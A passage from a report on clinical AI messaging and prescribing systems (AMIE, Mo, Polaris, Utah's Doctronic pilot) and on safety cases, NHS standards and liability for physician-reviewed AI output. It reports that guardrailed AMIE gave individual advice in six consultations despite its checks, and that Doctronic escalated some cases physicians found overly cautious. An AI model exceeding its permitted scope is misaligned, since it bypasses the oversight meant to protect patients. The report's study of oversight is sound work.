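| Favourable ratings for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

Guardrailed AMIE performed about as well as the clinicians or better on every measure, but the comparison favours it because the clinicians had to consult by text and withhold advice, which is not how they normally work. The researchers acknowledge that the study probably underestimates the clinicians.

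The reviewing physicians accepted 56 of guardrailed AMIE's 60 messages, but independent physicians judged the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of the cases. At least 26 of the acceptances were therefore not judged appropriate. The usual complaint was that the reviewer had not edited the notes properly. The reviewers' edits made the diagnosis worse in 21.7% of cases and improved it in only 6.7%. These findings fit the evidence from Biro's simulation that clinicians are poor at correcting convincing drafts.

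Leaving the decision to a physician also doesn't protect patients from everything that happens during the conversation. In six of the 60 consultations, guardrailed AMIE gave individual advice despite the second model's checks. It also covered only 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important. This was better than the 40% and 52% in the comparison groups, but the reviewing physician still had no answers to the questions AMIE hadn't asked.

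Delay is another danger, because an emergency can't wait for a physician to reach it in a queue. Reviewers often had to add an escalation to the notes from all three groups. In one example from the study, AMIE's note did not mention that the patient might need hospital care.

Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text. However, the consultation times came from an earlier study, and a clinic that normally sees patients in person or by phone might save a different amount of time.

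### Mo: review within 15 minutes

Mo, a chat assistant from the French health insurer Alan, gives patients medical information without waiting for a physician to review it. A physician rates its replies within 15 minutes. That is quick enough to correct many mistakes, but the patient may already have acted on the reply.

Whether 15 minutes is soon enough depends on the mistake. If the woman who felt shivery after chemotherapy had received the drafted reply about paracetamol at 6:40, a correction at 6:55 would still have given her time to get to hospital. But if Mo wrongly told a man that he could take a second heart tablet, he might swallow it within a minute. Quick review therefore works better for false reassurance, where the harm comes from waiting, than for wrong instructions that a patient can follow at once.

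A simple calculation shows what this costs:

harm prevented = H × (1 − a) × d × r

Here H is the number of replies that would cause harm if left uncorrected, and a is the share of patients receiving them who act before the review. The physician catches a share d of the remaining errors, and a share r of the patients who received the caught errors see the correction in time.

Suppose a system sends 100 harmful replies and 20 of the patients act on them immediately. If a physician reviews the replies after they are sent, catches 80% of the remaining errors, and 90% of those patients see the correction in time, the review prevents harm in 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 58 cases. If the same physician reviewed the replies before they were sent, the review would prevent harm in 80 cases. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a physician who finds a dangerous error should phone the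 patient instead of adding another message to the chat. They also suggest holding back replies about doses until a physician has read them.

The arrangement works only while a physician is on duty. If Mo kept answering overnight with nobody to rate its replies, a patient could wait hours for a correction. Automation bias also remains a problem.

### Hippocratic AI: software supervisors and handoff

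Hippocratic AI, a US company, makes a telephone system called Polaris that relies even more on software. One model talks to the patient while more than 30 others check for particular risks, such as an overdose or an unsuitable over-the-counter medicine. Some of these models assess whether to pass the call to a person. The system can also pause to check information before a sensitive action. Its relatively low-risk tasks include booking appointments, filling in health questionnaires and preparing patients for procedures.

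*Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), which the company wrote, reports a "clinical safety score" of 99.9% across more than 10 million real patient calls. The score's meaning depends on how many of those calls clinicians reviewed, how they chose them and what they counted as unsafe. If the score is the share of calls that were safe, the remaining 0.1% would be about 10,000 unsafe calls. The report also counts more than 115 million patient interactions, so a rate per interaction would look much lower than a rate per call.

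The company also gives error rates for particular tasks, from its own audits of live calls:

| Task | GPT-4o | Polaris's main model alone | Full Polaris system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results and vital signs | 18.0% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Medications | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Escalation to a person | 15.0% | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Recognition of medical words | 12.8% | 7.3% | 7.3% |

To reduce escalation errors from 7.4% to 0.07%, the supervising models must prevent about 99 of every 100 the main model would make. This is possible if each has a narrow job, such as comparing a dose with a limit. But independent evidence on software checks suggests a much smaller reduction, partly because models often share errors. A rate as low as 0.01% is also hard to establish, since the rule of three requires about 30,000 checked cases without an error. The comparison with GPT-4o is little guide to how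 Polaris compares with newer models.

Even with the supervising models, the system gets 7.3% of medical words wrong when it turns speech into text (last row of the table). If a patient says "fifteen milligrams" and the software transcribes it as "fifty", every supervising model may receive the same wrong number. Mukherjee and colleagues recognise this problem, and Polaris asks patients to confirm unclear answers. According to their figures, the full system makes errors in 2.0% of these clarifications, compared with 7.8% for the main model alone.

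A patient can mention a serious problem during a routine call, just as she can in a portal message. If the system doesn't recognise the problem and transfer her, no clinician will know about the mistake until someone reviews the recording or she seeks help.

### Automatic prescription renewal in Utah

In January 2026 Utah signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, to test automatic prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* required a licensed practitioner to authorise every request during the first phase. The pilot was still in that phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so there is no confirmed evidence yet of how the system performs when it renews prescriptions by itself. Some reports described the programme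 as already working without physicians, including Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which described renewals "without physician involvement" but also mentioned that physicians would review the first ones.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software reads the label and checks Surescripts, a US prescription network, for a newer prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.

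The system then asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working and whether the patient has had the necessary laboratory tests. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health problems. If the answers fit its guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. It cannot start new drugs, change treatment or renew controlled substances. Fierce Healthcare reports that the list covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control, and leaves out injectables.

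These limits prevent some serious mistakes, but a familiar drug, such as lisinopril for blood pressure, can become unsafe when the patient's condition changes. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that Doctronic's system can't measure a patient's blood pressure, while a pharmacist can. The agreement requires Doctronic to tell pharmacists that a renewal came from an AI system, and they can refer any concern to a physician. This can help protect the patient if the pharmacist has time to check the renewal.

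The system can also miss information in the patient's medical record. A patient may honestly say that his last blood test was fine when his doctor has just received a worrying kidney result. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to existing health records. Slides from the State of Utah later listed better record access and continuity of care among the improvements to the programme. The state also removed one drug from the list and started an independent evaluation.

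The first five months of results come from Doctronic's own physicians. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered the referral overly cautious in 31% of those cases.

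When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of recommended cases. This way of counting favours the system because the second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, and a second look at the approved cases might have led to objections too. The state says reviewers agree with the system about as often as they agree with each other. That makes the 91% more impressive, but two physicians can make the same mistake when both rely on the same incomplete information.

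After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and the cases in which physicians disagreed with the system carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, although the state believes its safeguards greatly reduce the danger to ordinary users. Because a physician authorised every renewal, the lack of serious incidents reflects the software and the physicians together, and can't show how many harmful renewals the software on its own would have sent to a pharmacy.

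Doctronic plans to check only 10% of cases in the second phase and to check cases at random in the third. If the system received 1,000 requests and performed as it did in the first phase, it would recommend 720 renewals, and a physician who reviewed them all would question about 65. With a 10% sample, physicians would see only six or seven of those 65. Most of the others would probably be harmless, since a second physician usually disagreed with the first one's request for more information. But in about 22 of the 720 cases, neither physician found the renewal appropriate, and physicians checking a 10% sample would miss about 20 of them.

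Physicians' groups have objected to the pilot. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot because renewing a prescription can involve reassessing the patient and adjusting the dose. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. The American College of Physicians (2026) has since called for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

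The state's reply answers the objection only for the first phase. Justifying the move to the second phase will require evidence about what happens to patients when no physician checks their renewals beforehand. Doctronic's earlier result, a 99.2% match with clinicians' treatment plans, doesn't provide that evidence because it came from 500 urgent care consultations.

The system may also change during the pilot. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust it to approve more renewals where it had been too cautious, and the company hopes to add more drugs later. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first received. A change that reduces unnecessary escalations could also reduce necessary ones, so the state would need new results before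 relaxing physician review.

### What each arrangement can prevent

The arrangements differ mainly in when a clinician can act:

| Arrangement | When a clinician acts | What this can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task with escalation (Dora) | When the system passes on a case | Harm to patients whose problem the system recognises | The system gives wrong advice or misses a warning sign |
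| Live supervision (AMIE) | During the conversation | Harm from errors that the supervisor notices | The patient reads an error before the supervisor reacts |
| Decision left to a physician (guardrailed AMIE) | Before the patient receives a diagnosis or plan | Wrong advice that the physician notices | The system gives advice anyway, misses a question or delays urgent care |
| Review within 15 minutes (Mo) | Soon after each reply | Harm that takes longer than 15 minutes to develop | The patient acts at once or never sees the correction |
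| Software supervisors with handoff (Hippocratic AI) | When the system transfers a call, or in a later review | Harm in transferred calls, and repeated faults in later calls | No clinician hears about an emergency that the software misses |
| Approval of every renewal (Utah, first phase) | Before the prescription reaches the pharmacy | Unsuitable renewals that the physician notices | The system and the physician lack the same information |
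| A 10% sample (Utah, second phase) | In one case in ten | Common faults in later cases | Physicians never see most individual errors |

Suppose a patient who has recently had cataract surgery says, "It's gone a bit dark in that eye since this morning, but I expect it's just healing." Sudden loss of vision needs urgent attention, but the system replies that blurred vision is normal. A live supervisor could correct this within seconds, and a physician reviewing replies within 15 minutes could phone the patient. If the system escalates only the cases it recognises as urgent, the patient may go on waiting for the eye to improve. If clinicians review only a 10% sample of conversations, there is a 90% chance that none of them will read this one.

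If the system leaves every decision to a physician, it might avoid the false reassurance. But the patient could still lose sight in the eye while waiting for the review, so the system would also need a time limit.

A hospital could combine these arrangements by having Dora handle routine questions and transfer the call immediately if the patient mentions any change in vision, with a clinician reading the transcript within 15 minutes whenever the system recommends discharge. This would take far less time than supervising every call live. If the software missed the warning sign, the clinician could still phone this patient back, provided she read the patient's own words and not just a summary such as "mild blurring, healing normally".

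## The safety case and where it depends on physicians' judgement

Before a hospital lets software phone patients or answer their messages, someone has to decide whether that is safe enough. A safety case sets out the reasons for the decision so that others can check them. According to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, the nuclear industry first used safety cases, and the petrochemical industry, the military and the railways in the United Kingdom later adopted them. England's National Health Service (NHS) now expects them for health software.

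### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the software sends each reply to the right patient". The evidence might be a test in which 3,000 replies all went to the right patients. The argument is the reason this result supports the claim, for example that the test included patients with the same name. Without the argument, a reader can't tell whether software that handled 3,000 easy cases would also handle hard ones.

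A claim holds only for a stated context of use, which includes the patients, task, staff and software version. Dora's published trial supports claims about an early version that phoned patients three weeks after cataract surgery. It provides little evidence about a newer version that phones people two days after a hernia operation.

The ambulance protocol distinguishes two ways of arguing that a system is safe. In a compliance-based argument, the developer shows that it followed the required technical standards. A messaging tool could meet every standard for encryption and record-keeping and still advise a feverish chemotherapy patient to rest at home. In a risk-based argument, which is usual for clinical safety cases, the developer must show that it understood all the relevant risks and dealt with them sufficiently.

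Developers and hospitals keep track of these risks in a hazard log, a running list of the ways a system could contribute to harm. An entry for software that answers refill requests might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software renews a medicine that is harming the patient |
| Possible causes | It treats a message about side effects as a simple refill, or the patient doesn't mention the side effects |
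| Possible harm | Stomach bleeding from a painkiller |
| Safeguards | A check for symptoms before sorting, and a question about side effects before each renewal |
| Evidence | Results of the symptom check on real messages |
| Remaining risk | High severity, low likelihood |
| Person responsible | The clinic's lead pharmacist |

A safety case can't cover a hazard that nobody thought of, so it matters who helps to write the hazard log. An engineer will probably think of a crashed server, while a cancer nurse is more likely to think of a patient who calls the start of a dangerous infection "a cold".

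Language models make safety cases harder to write. Lee's team explains that engineers traditionally design a system to a specification and can expect the same input to produce the same output. Developers discover much of what a language model can do only after training it. They often have no agreed correct answer to test the output against, so they argue that the system is no worse than the existing one, which may never have had a safety case. The supplier may also change the model without telling the hospital.

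### The English standards and the clinical safety officer

The NHS has two safety standards for health software. Under DCB0129, manufacturers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 covers the hospitals, general practices and other organisations that use the software. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the first versions date from 2009 and the current ones (DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2) from 2018.

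The manufacturer must give its safety case report to the organisation that will use the software. NHS guidance contrasts this with ISO 14971, an international standard for managing medical device risks. Under that standard, a manufacturer can keep most of its risk documents private, but it must disclose the remaining risks in the instructions, manual or labelling. A hospital needs the full report to see whether the manufacturer tested the software on patients like its own.

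The clinical safety officer signs off the software as safe to use. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* lists tasks the officer can have, including running hazard workshops, weighing the evidence that staff have reduced or accepted each risk, and reviewing the safety case. The officer must be a registered health or care professional, such as a physician, nurse or social worker. An officer who trained as a social worker would need a physician's help to judge whether it matters that a summary left out a potassium result.

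DCB0129 and DCB0160 are both still in force. NHS England's directory lists each as "active", with DCB0129 under the entry *Clinical Risk Management* (2018). *Clinical Safety*, a mandatory NHS England standard that took effect on 20 July 2026, also requires organisations that develop or modify IT systems to manage clinical risk.

NHS England calls DCB0129 and DCB0160 mandatory, but for now the law only requires health bodies to "have regard to" them. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 introduced a stronger duty to comply and made it possible to extend that duty to IT suppliers. NHS England will probably use these powers when it revises the standards. A public consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026, and a report on the responses is due to follow.

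NHS England acknowledges that the current standards don't adequately cover artificial intelligence. It has consulted on whether to extend its guidance to AI, set fewer requirements for lower-risk products, and allow people who aren't registered professionals to become safety officers.

Many organisations don't follow the existing standards. Researchers asked 239 NHS organisations about the digital technologies they used, and the replies covered 14,848 technologies. Only 17% had full safety assurance and 70% had no documented assurance, according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* reports that 211 organisations responded, with an average of 1.1 full-time safety officers each. That is roughly one officer for every 64 technologies.

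Even a complete set of documents may be weak evidence that a product is safe. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* points out that the standards don't define a good safety case or provide for auditing its quality, and that people can qualify as safety officers with minimal instruction. Clive Flashman, the chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, thinks the standards are the right instrument, but argues in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* (2026) that organisations have reduced them to paperwork for procurement. A hospital that receives a safety case from a supplier therefore still has to test its claims.

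### A safety case for automatic refill replies

Suppose a clinic wants software to answer refill requests by itself. The context of use is narrow. It covers adults who write through the portal to ask for one of 40 medicines for long-term conditions, which their physician has prescribed in the past year and authorised for repeat supply. The software sends the request to the pharmacy and tells the patient. It passes everything else to a nurse. The clinic, which is invented, expects 10,000 of these requests a year and makes six claims:

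1. Each reply reaches the right patient.
2. The drug, dose and pharmacy in the reply match the clinic's records.
3. The software passes at least 95% of requests that mention a worrying symptom to a nurse.
4. Patients can safely refill any of the 40 medicines without a new medical assessment, as long as their blood tests are up to date.
5. A nurse deals with each escalated request within the time limit.
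6. The remaining risk is acceptable.

The clinic can count how many test replies reach the right patient. If all of 3,000 replies do, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the error rate. The test should include awkward cases, such as a mother who uses her own account to ask for her adult son's inhaler. The clinic can also confirm delivery from the portal's log, though this doesn't show that the patient has read the message.

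A fixed rule can compare the drug, dose and pharmacy in a reply with the clinic's records, but those records may be out of date. Suppose a hospital cardiologist halves a patient's dose on Monday and the letter reaches the clinic on Friday. A reply on Wednesday that confirms the old dose would match the records and still be wrong. The claim that replies match the records would be true, but it would not protect this patient. The clinic needs another claim about how quickly outside changes reach its medication list, or the software could ask patients whether anyone has changed their dose.

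The claim about symptoms needs a test on real messages, because language models can do much better on scripted ones. If one request in 50 mentions a worrying symptom, the clinic would need about 2,950 requests to find 59 that do. The software would then have to catch all 59 to support the 95% figure.

Someone also has to decide which symptoms are worrying. Lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, often causes a dry cough, which is usually harmless. The drug can also make the lips and tongue swell, which can block the airway. Any physician would want the software to escalate the swelling, but physicians might disagree about the cough. Until they settle this, the clinic can't calculate the software's sensitivity.

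Physicians and pharmacists can draw up the list of 40 medicines and decide which blood tests each one requires. For lisinopril, they might require a kidney and potassium test within the past year, and software can check the date. The list still won't suit every patient. A woman of 84 who has fallen twice this month might be better off with less blood pressure medicine, even though her tests are up to date and she has asked for her usual tablets. The clinic could exclude patients with a recent fall, but only if someone has recorded it.

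The clinic can check its logs and send dummy requests, including during holidays, to measure how quickly nurses respond. But physicians have to set the time limits. A nurse could reasonably take a day to answer a question about a tablet's colour, but a patient with swollen lips needs help within minutes.

The claim that the remaining risk is acceptable is the hardest to test. Suppose staff now take two days to answer a refill request, and 30 patients a year miss doses as a result. The software would reduce that number to three. But if it catches only 95% of the 200 requests a year that mention a worrying symptom, ten patients would get a refill but no call from a nurse.

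To weigh 27 fewer patients with missed doses against ten missed symptoms, the clinic has to decide how bad each outcome is. Missing two days of a cholesterol drug does little harm, but missing two days of an epilepsy drug can cause a seizure. The clinic also needs to know how many worrying symptoms its staff overlook today. If they miss 20 of the 200, the software would reduce both missed doses and missed symptoms. Clinics seldom have this figure, so they should collect it before switching the software on.

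### What settles each claim

A clinic can settle some claims by measurement alone. Others need physicians to set a standard before anyone can measure anything, and some need a physician's judgement about each patient. The same divisions apply to handover notes:

| What settles the claim | Refill replies | Handover notes |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement alone | The drug name matches the medication list | The potassium result matches the laboratory's |
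| Measurement against a standard that physicians set | The software escalates worrying symptoms | The note includes every result that the night doctor may need to act on |
| A physician's judgement in each case | This woman should stay on her usual dose despite her falls | This patient is a "watcher" tonight |

A physician's opinion adds little to the safety case on questions that engineers can answer by measurement, such as whether messages arrive or drug names match.

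Physicians have to decide which omissions matter, how severe a possible harm is, and how much clinical risk is tolerable. They should write these standards down before the test, because if they see the results first, they may be tempted to dismiss omissions as unimportant. MedFactEval follows this order, with physicians naming the key facts first. Physicians need not decide alone what risk is acceptable. Flashman notes that under the current standards an organisation accepts the remaining risk on behalf of its patients, and he wants patients to be involved in the process.

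Some decisions depend on details that no general standard can cover. If a patient's blood pressure drops overnight, the usual contingency plan might be to give fluids, but this could be dangerous for someone with a failing heart. A blood thinner lowers the risk of stroke in a man with an irregular heartbeat, but raises the risk of a serious bleed if he keeps falling. Two such men with the same test results may reasonably choose differently if one fears a stroke more than anything else. A physician may also need to say that a diagnosis is still in doubt, even though it appears as fact in every note in the chart.

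Hospitals can sometimes replace these judgements with a rule, such as a score based on vital signs, but a score can't include a worry that the nurse hasn't recorded. Where a decision needs individual judgement, the hospital should argue in its safety case that a suitable physician will make the decision in time and with the right information, rather than that software will get it right.

### "It is safe because a physician reviews it"

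Hospitals often make this argument in a single sentence, but it has four premises, each of which needs its own evidence. The physician must have the information needed to find the error, have time to look for it, notice it, and be able to act on it.

A hospital could test whether physicians have the information they need by collecting drafts with known errors and asking specialists whether the reviewer's screen contains enough to reveal each one. In the earlier example of the woman who felt shivery after chemotherapy, the inbox showed the nurse neither the treatment nor the patient's own words.

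Evidence about review time should come from the busiest hours, because a weekly average can hide a rushed Monday morning. Suppose a physician has 30 minutes to review 60 drafts, or 30 seconds for each. The San Diego reply about knee and elbow pain is 103 words long, which takes about 26 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. That leaves about four seconds for the patient's message and the chart. A hospital can use its logs to check how much time physicians had before it blames anyone for careless review.

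Most physicians in Biro's simulation did not notice errors in the drafts. Hospitals can measure whether physicians notice errors by planting drafts that contain them, and should report the results separately for wrong facts, omissions and missed emergencies.

Finally, the physician must be able to prevent the harm. She needs the authority to stop the message, and perhaps the whole system if she sees the same fault repeatedly. She also needs somewhere to send the patient. If she realises on Friday evening that a man should be seen that night but can offer only a Tuesday appointment, she hasn't solved the problem. A hospital can test whether physicians are able to prevent harm by running drills and following up what happened after each correction.

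The safety case needs every premise to hold, so small weaknesses compound. Suppose physicians have the necessary information for 90% of harmful drafts, have enough time for 90% of those, notice the error in 90% of the drafts that remain, and can act on 90% of the errors they notice. Review would then prevent about 66% of the harm (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If physicians have the information for only half of the harmful drafts, review can prevent at most 50% of the harm, however well they are trained.

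Published studies provide little of this evidence. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviews 11 studies of AI tools that advise clinicians. Four described safeguards, including human oversight, but none reported how often clinicians agreed with the tool or overrode it. Without those figures, a reader can't tell whether the clinicians were checking the advice or just following it.

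### Why physicians' judgement needs testing too

One could object that this overrates physicians' judgement. Physicians miss errors and disagree about harm, as they did over the antibiotic draft in Stanford's ward trial. When they edited guardrailed AMIE's notes, they made the diagnosis worse about three times as often as they improved it. A safety case that treats a physician's opinion as the final answer leaves its central assumption untested.

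The objection is right about checks that only compare one text with another. Software can compare 200 doses with 200 medication lists equally well at any hour. Most of the physicians in Biro's simulation didn't correct a misspelled drug name. Leaving such checks to software should make them more reliable, and gives physicians more time for questions that software handles badly.

For the remaining questions, hospitals can measure how far physicians agree. Suppose two physicians independently rate 100 omissions as serious or not serious. Both rate ten as serious, only the first rates another eight as serious, only the second rates another seven as serious, and neither rates the other 75 as serious. They agree on 85% of the omissions, but most of these are omissions that neither considers serious. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, is only 0.48. Of the 25 omissions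 that at least one physician rates as serious, they agree on ten.

The share of serious omissions is therefore 10% if both physicians must agree and 25% if one is enough. It is better to test the safety case with both figures than to have the physicians discuss their ratings until they settle on one, which could hide a real disagreement. If the system is still acceptable at 25%, the disagreement doesn't matter. If it is acceptable only at 10%, the safety case depends on a disputed judgement, and the safety officer should know that before signing. The hospital could also check the ratings by finding out whether the omissions actually misled the next doctor.

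A more radical objection is that nobody makes human clinicians safe by approving each sentence they say. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026), which is mainly about mental health chatbots, points out that therapists have professional codes, long training and regular supervision, in which a colleague looks for problems in their work over time. It proposes that developers of health AI show regulators three corresponding things: the values they want the system to follow, how they trained it to follow them, and how they will oversee it in use.

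This is a useful reminder that approving every reply is only one form of oversight and can miss harms that build up over many conversations. A chatbot might reassure an anxious patient so often that he becomes dependent on it, even though each reply looks harmless. But the proposal is an argument by analogy, and no results yet show that systems built this way are safer. Even with a good account of how a developer trained its model, the refill clinic would still have to measure how many worrying symptoms the software misses.

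### An ethics assurance case for Dora

A system can be safe enough and still be unfair to some of the people it affects. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) extended the safety case to cover such unfairness and tried it on Dora, which did not use large language models at the time. Three of the six researchers worked for Ufonia, Dora's developer, and the others at the University of York.

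Their main claim is that using Dora for its intended purpose and in its intended setting is ethically acceptable, which they define to mean that nobody affected could reasonably object. To support this, they have to show that benefits, risks and limits on personal autonomy are distributed fairly among patients, frontline clinicians, hospitals and Ufonia. This depends on claims that Dora brings benefits, causes no unjustified harm and doesn't unduly restrict anyone's autonomy. The researchers worked through these claims in four workshops, one of which examined the assumptions and evidence behind the others.

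The benefits to patients and hospitals were the easiest to support. In one study, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave Dora a median of 9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. Another compared 92 follow-ups by Dora with 97 ordinary ones and estimated savings of about £2,550. Patients who can't use Dora, for example because they don't speak English, may still benefit if it frees clinicians' time. After introducing Dora, one cataract service aimed to cut its average wait for follow-up from six weeks to three or four.

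The researchers found it much harder to show that Dora was fair to clinicians. Clinicians would benefit only if hospitals let them use the saved time well. If Dora took all the simple cases, clinicians might burn out faster on the difficult ones, and trainees would get less practice with routine calls. Individual clinicians also had little say in whether to use Dora.

Once Dora had its list of patients, clinicians had less power to intervene. Dora can phone 80 people at once, and much of that advantage would disappear if a clinician had to be able to step into every call. Kaas and colleagues worry that clinicians could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for harm they had little power to prevent. A physician who has to approve 60 drafts in half an hour is in a similar position.

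The researchers found no clear case of a group that bore risks without a fair return, but this conclusion assumes that the limits on clinicians' autonomy are not "undue". The team could not say what would make them undue. NHS clinicians already follow many protocols they didn't choose, so such limits are normal, though not necessarily acceptable. The team also had no common scale for weighing a patient's convenience against a trainee's lost practice.

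These results were interim. The researchers held the first workshops among themselves and planned to invite patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers and regulators later. This is a serious gap, because it is hard to know whether anyone could reasonably object before asking the people most likely to. Even so, the exercise identified risks to clinicians that an ordinary safety case might have missed, and led to practical suggestions such as offering patients a call from a person or a number to ring with concerns.

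### When to reopen a safety case

A safety case describes a system at one time, and its claims can become false without anyone editing the document. For the refill software, the clinic could decide in advance which changes should lead to new tests:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model, or the clinic changes its instructions | Whether the software still recognises worrying symptoms |
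| The clinic takes on a new group of patients, such as the residents of a nursing home | The list of medicines, symptom detection, and whether replies reach the right person when carers write |
| The clinic changes its record system | Whether the drug, dose and pharmacy still match |
| Nurses leave, or the number of messages rises | Response times for escalated requests |
| A patient comes to harm, or nearly does | The claim that failed, and the hazard log |
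| The share of escalated requests suddenly falls | Whether the patients, the software or the record of escalations has changed |

A supplier may not tell a clinic about a model update. To catch unannounced updates, the clinic could run the same 200 stored requests through the software every night and compare the results with the previous night's. A sudden difference would suggest that something had changed. Before a planned update, the clinic could run the new version alongside the old one, without sending the new version's replies, and review the requests where their replies differ.

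The clinic should also define a failure before the system goes live, or staff may explain each one away. The protocol for *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications*, a planned trial in patients recovering from heart bypass surgery, does this well. Any serious complication or unplanned readmission counts as a possible missed case if the system gave no high-risk alert in the preceding 48 hours. Repeated alerts about patients who are not getting worse also count as errors. An independent board will review safety reports when the trial has enrolled 25%, 50% and 75% of its patients, and can hold extra meetings if something goes wrong. By contrast, only two of the 11 studies in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* planned structured monitoring for harm in advance.

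Another clinic with the same software may discover a fault first. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* recommends that NHS organisations share their assessments and quickly warn each other about incidents, and Flashman wants digital incidents to feed into the NHS's national system for learning from patient safety events. If 20 clinics each miss a symptom, each may put it down to bad luck, but similar reports from all of them would point to a software fault.

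An incident can happen even when the claims in a safety case are true. The refill clinic claimed that its software would catch at least 95% of the 200 requests a year that mention a worrying symptom, so it had already accepted up to ten misses a year. Suppose one of the missed requests comes from a patient whose stomach bleeds after an automatic refill of naproxen. The software may still have performed as the safety case predicted. If the physicians find that outcome intolerable, they need to reconsider the risk they agreed to accept, and perhaps take naproxen off the list, because new tests of the software's sensitivity won't settle whether that risk is acceptable.

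## Legal responsibility, disclosure and patients' wishes

A patient harmed by an automatic refill may want an explanation, compensation, or assurance that it won't happen to anyone else. She could turn to the clinician who approved the message, the clinic that sent it, or the company that made the software. According to NHS guidance quoted in Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, liability for AI products "remains complex and largely uncharted", with few court cases to clarify it.

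### Who answers for an automated text

Of the people who may be responsible for a text, the clinician who approves it is the easiest to identify. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* covers ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft notes or letters. It states that staff must check these drafts before adding them to a patient's record and are responsible for keeping the record correct. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital leaders, repeats that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving the software's output before anyone relies on it for patient care.

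NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that NHS organisations may still be liable for claims, particularly where they have a "non-delegable" duty of care, one they can't escape by giving the work to someone else. The 2026 letter asks boards to make sure that staff have training, incident reporting works, and it is clear who is accountable for decisions based on generated text.

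The developer's responsibility depends partly on its contract with the hospital. NHS England advises hospitals to secure the right to audit the product and manage changes to it, including updates to the model. The contract can set how the hospital and the developer share the cost of a claim, but the patient has no part in negotiating it.

Suppose a generated discharge summary leaves out a scan that a patient needs in six weeks, a doctor signs it, and a tumour grows unnoticed for a year. If the doctor could see the radiologist's advice on her screen and had plenty of time, she seems to be at fault. If the hospital gave her 30 seconds per summary, it shares the blame. The supplier may also be at fault if it changed the model and knew that omissions had become more common.

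To tell these situations apart, an investigator needs the original draft, the notes the model received, the doctor's edits, the time she had to review it and the software version. If the hospital keeps only the signed summary, the doctor's name is the only evidence left.

### California's notice and its exemption

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), or AB 3030, covers what patients must be told about the source of a message. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the National Law Review. Counsel Stack's legal database entry *California § 1339.75*, stored in May 2026, lists the 2024 enactment and no later amendment.

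The law applies to health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages about a patient's health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it, along with clear instructions for reaching a person. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email and stay on the screen throughout an online chat or video. In a phone call, the patient must hear it at the beginning and the end.

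Messages about appointments, billing and other clerical matters need no notice. The Medical Board of California, which supported the bill, reported in its *Legislative Analysis* (2024) that legislators made clear before the bill passed that the duty covered only clinical information. Messages that mix clerical and clinical content are harder to classify. A reply that confirms a refill and adds that dizziness is a normal side effect contains clinical information, even if the clinic's software has filed the request as clerical.

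A handover note from one doctor to another also needs no notice, because it isn't a communication with the patient. The law doesn't impose the duty on developers either. The state can take action against facilities and clinics through their licences, and the medical boards can discipline physicians. AB 3030 doesn't provide for compensation, so an injured patient would have to rely on other law.

The most important exception covers any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed". The provider doesn't have to be a physician or know the patient. The law doesn't define a review, set a minimum time for it, or require the reviewer to open the chart.

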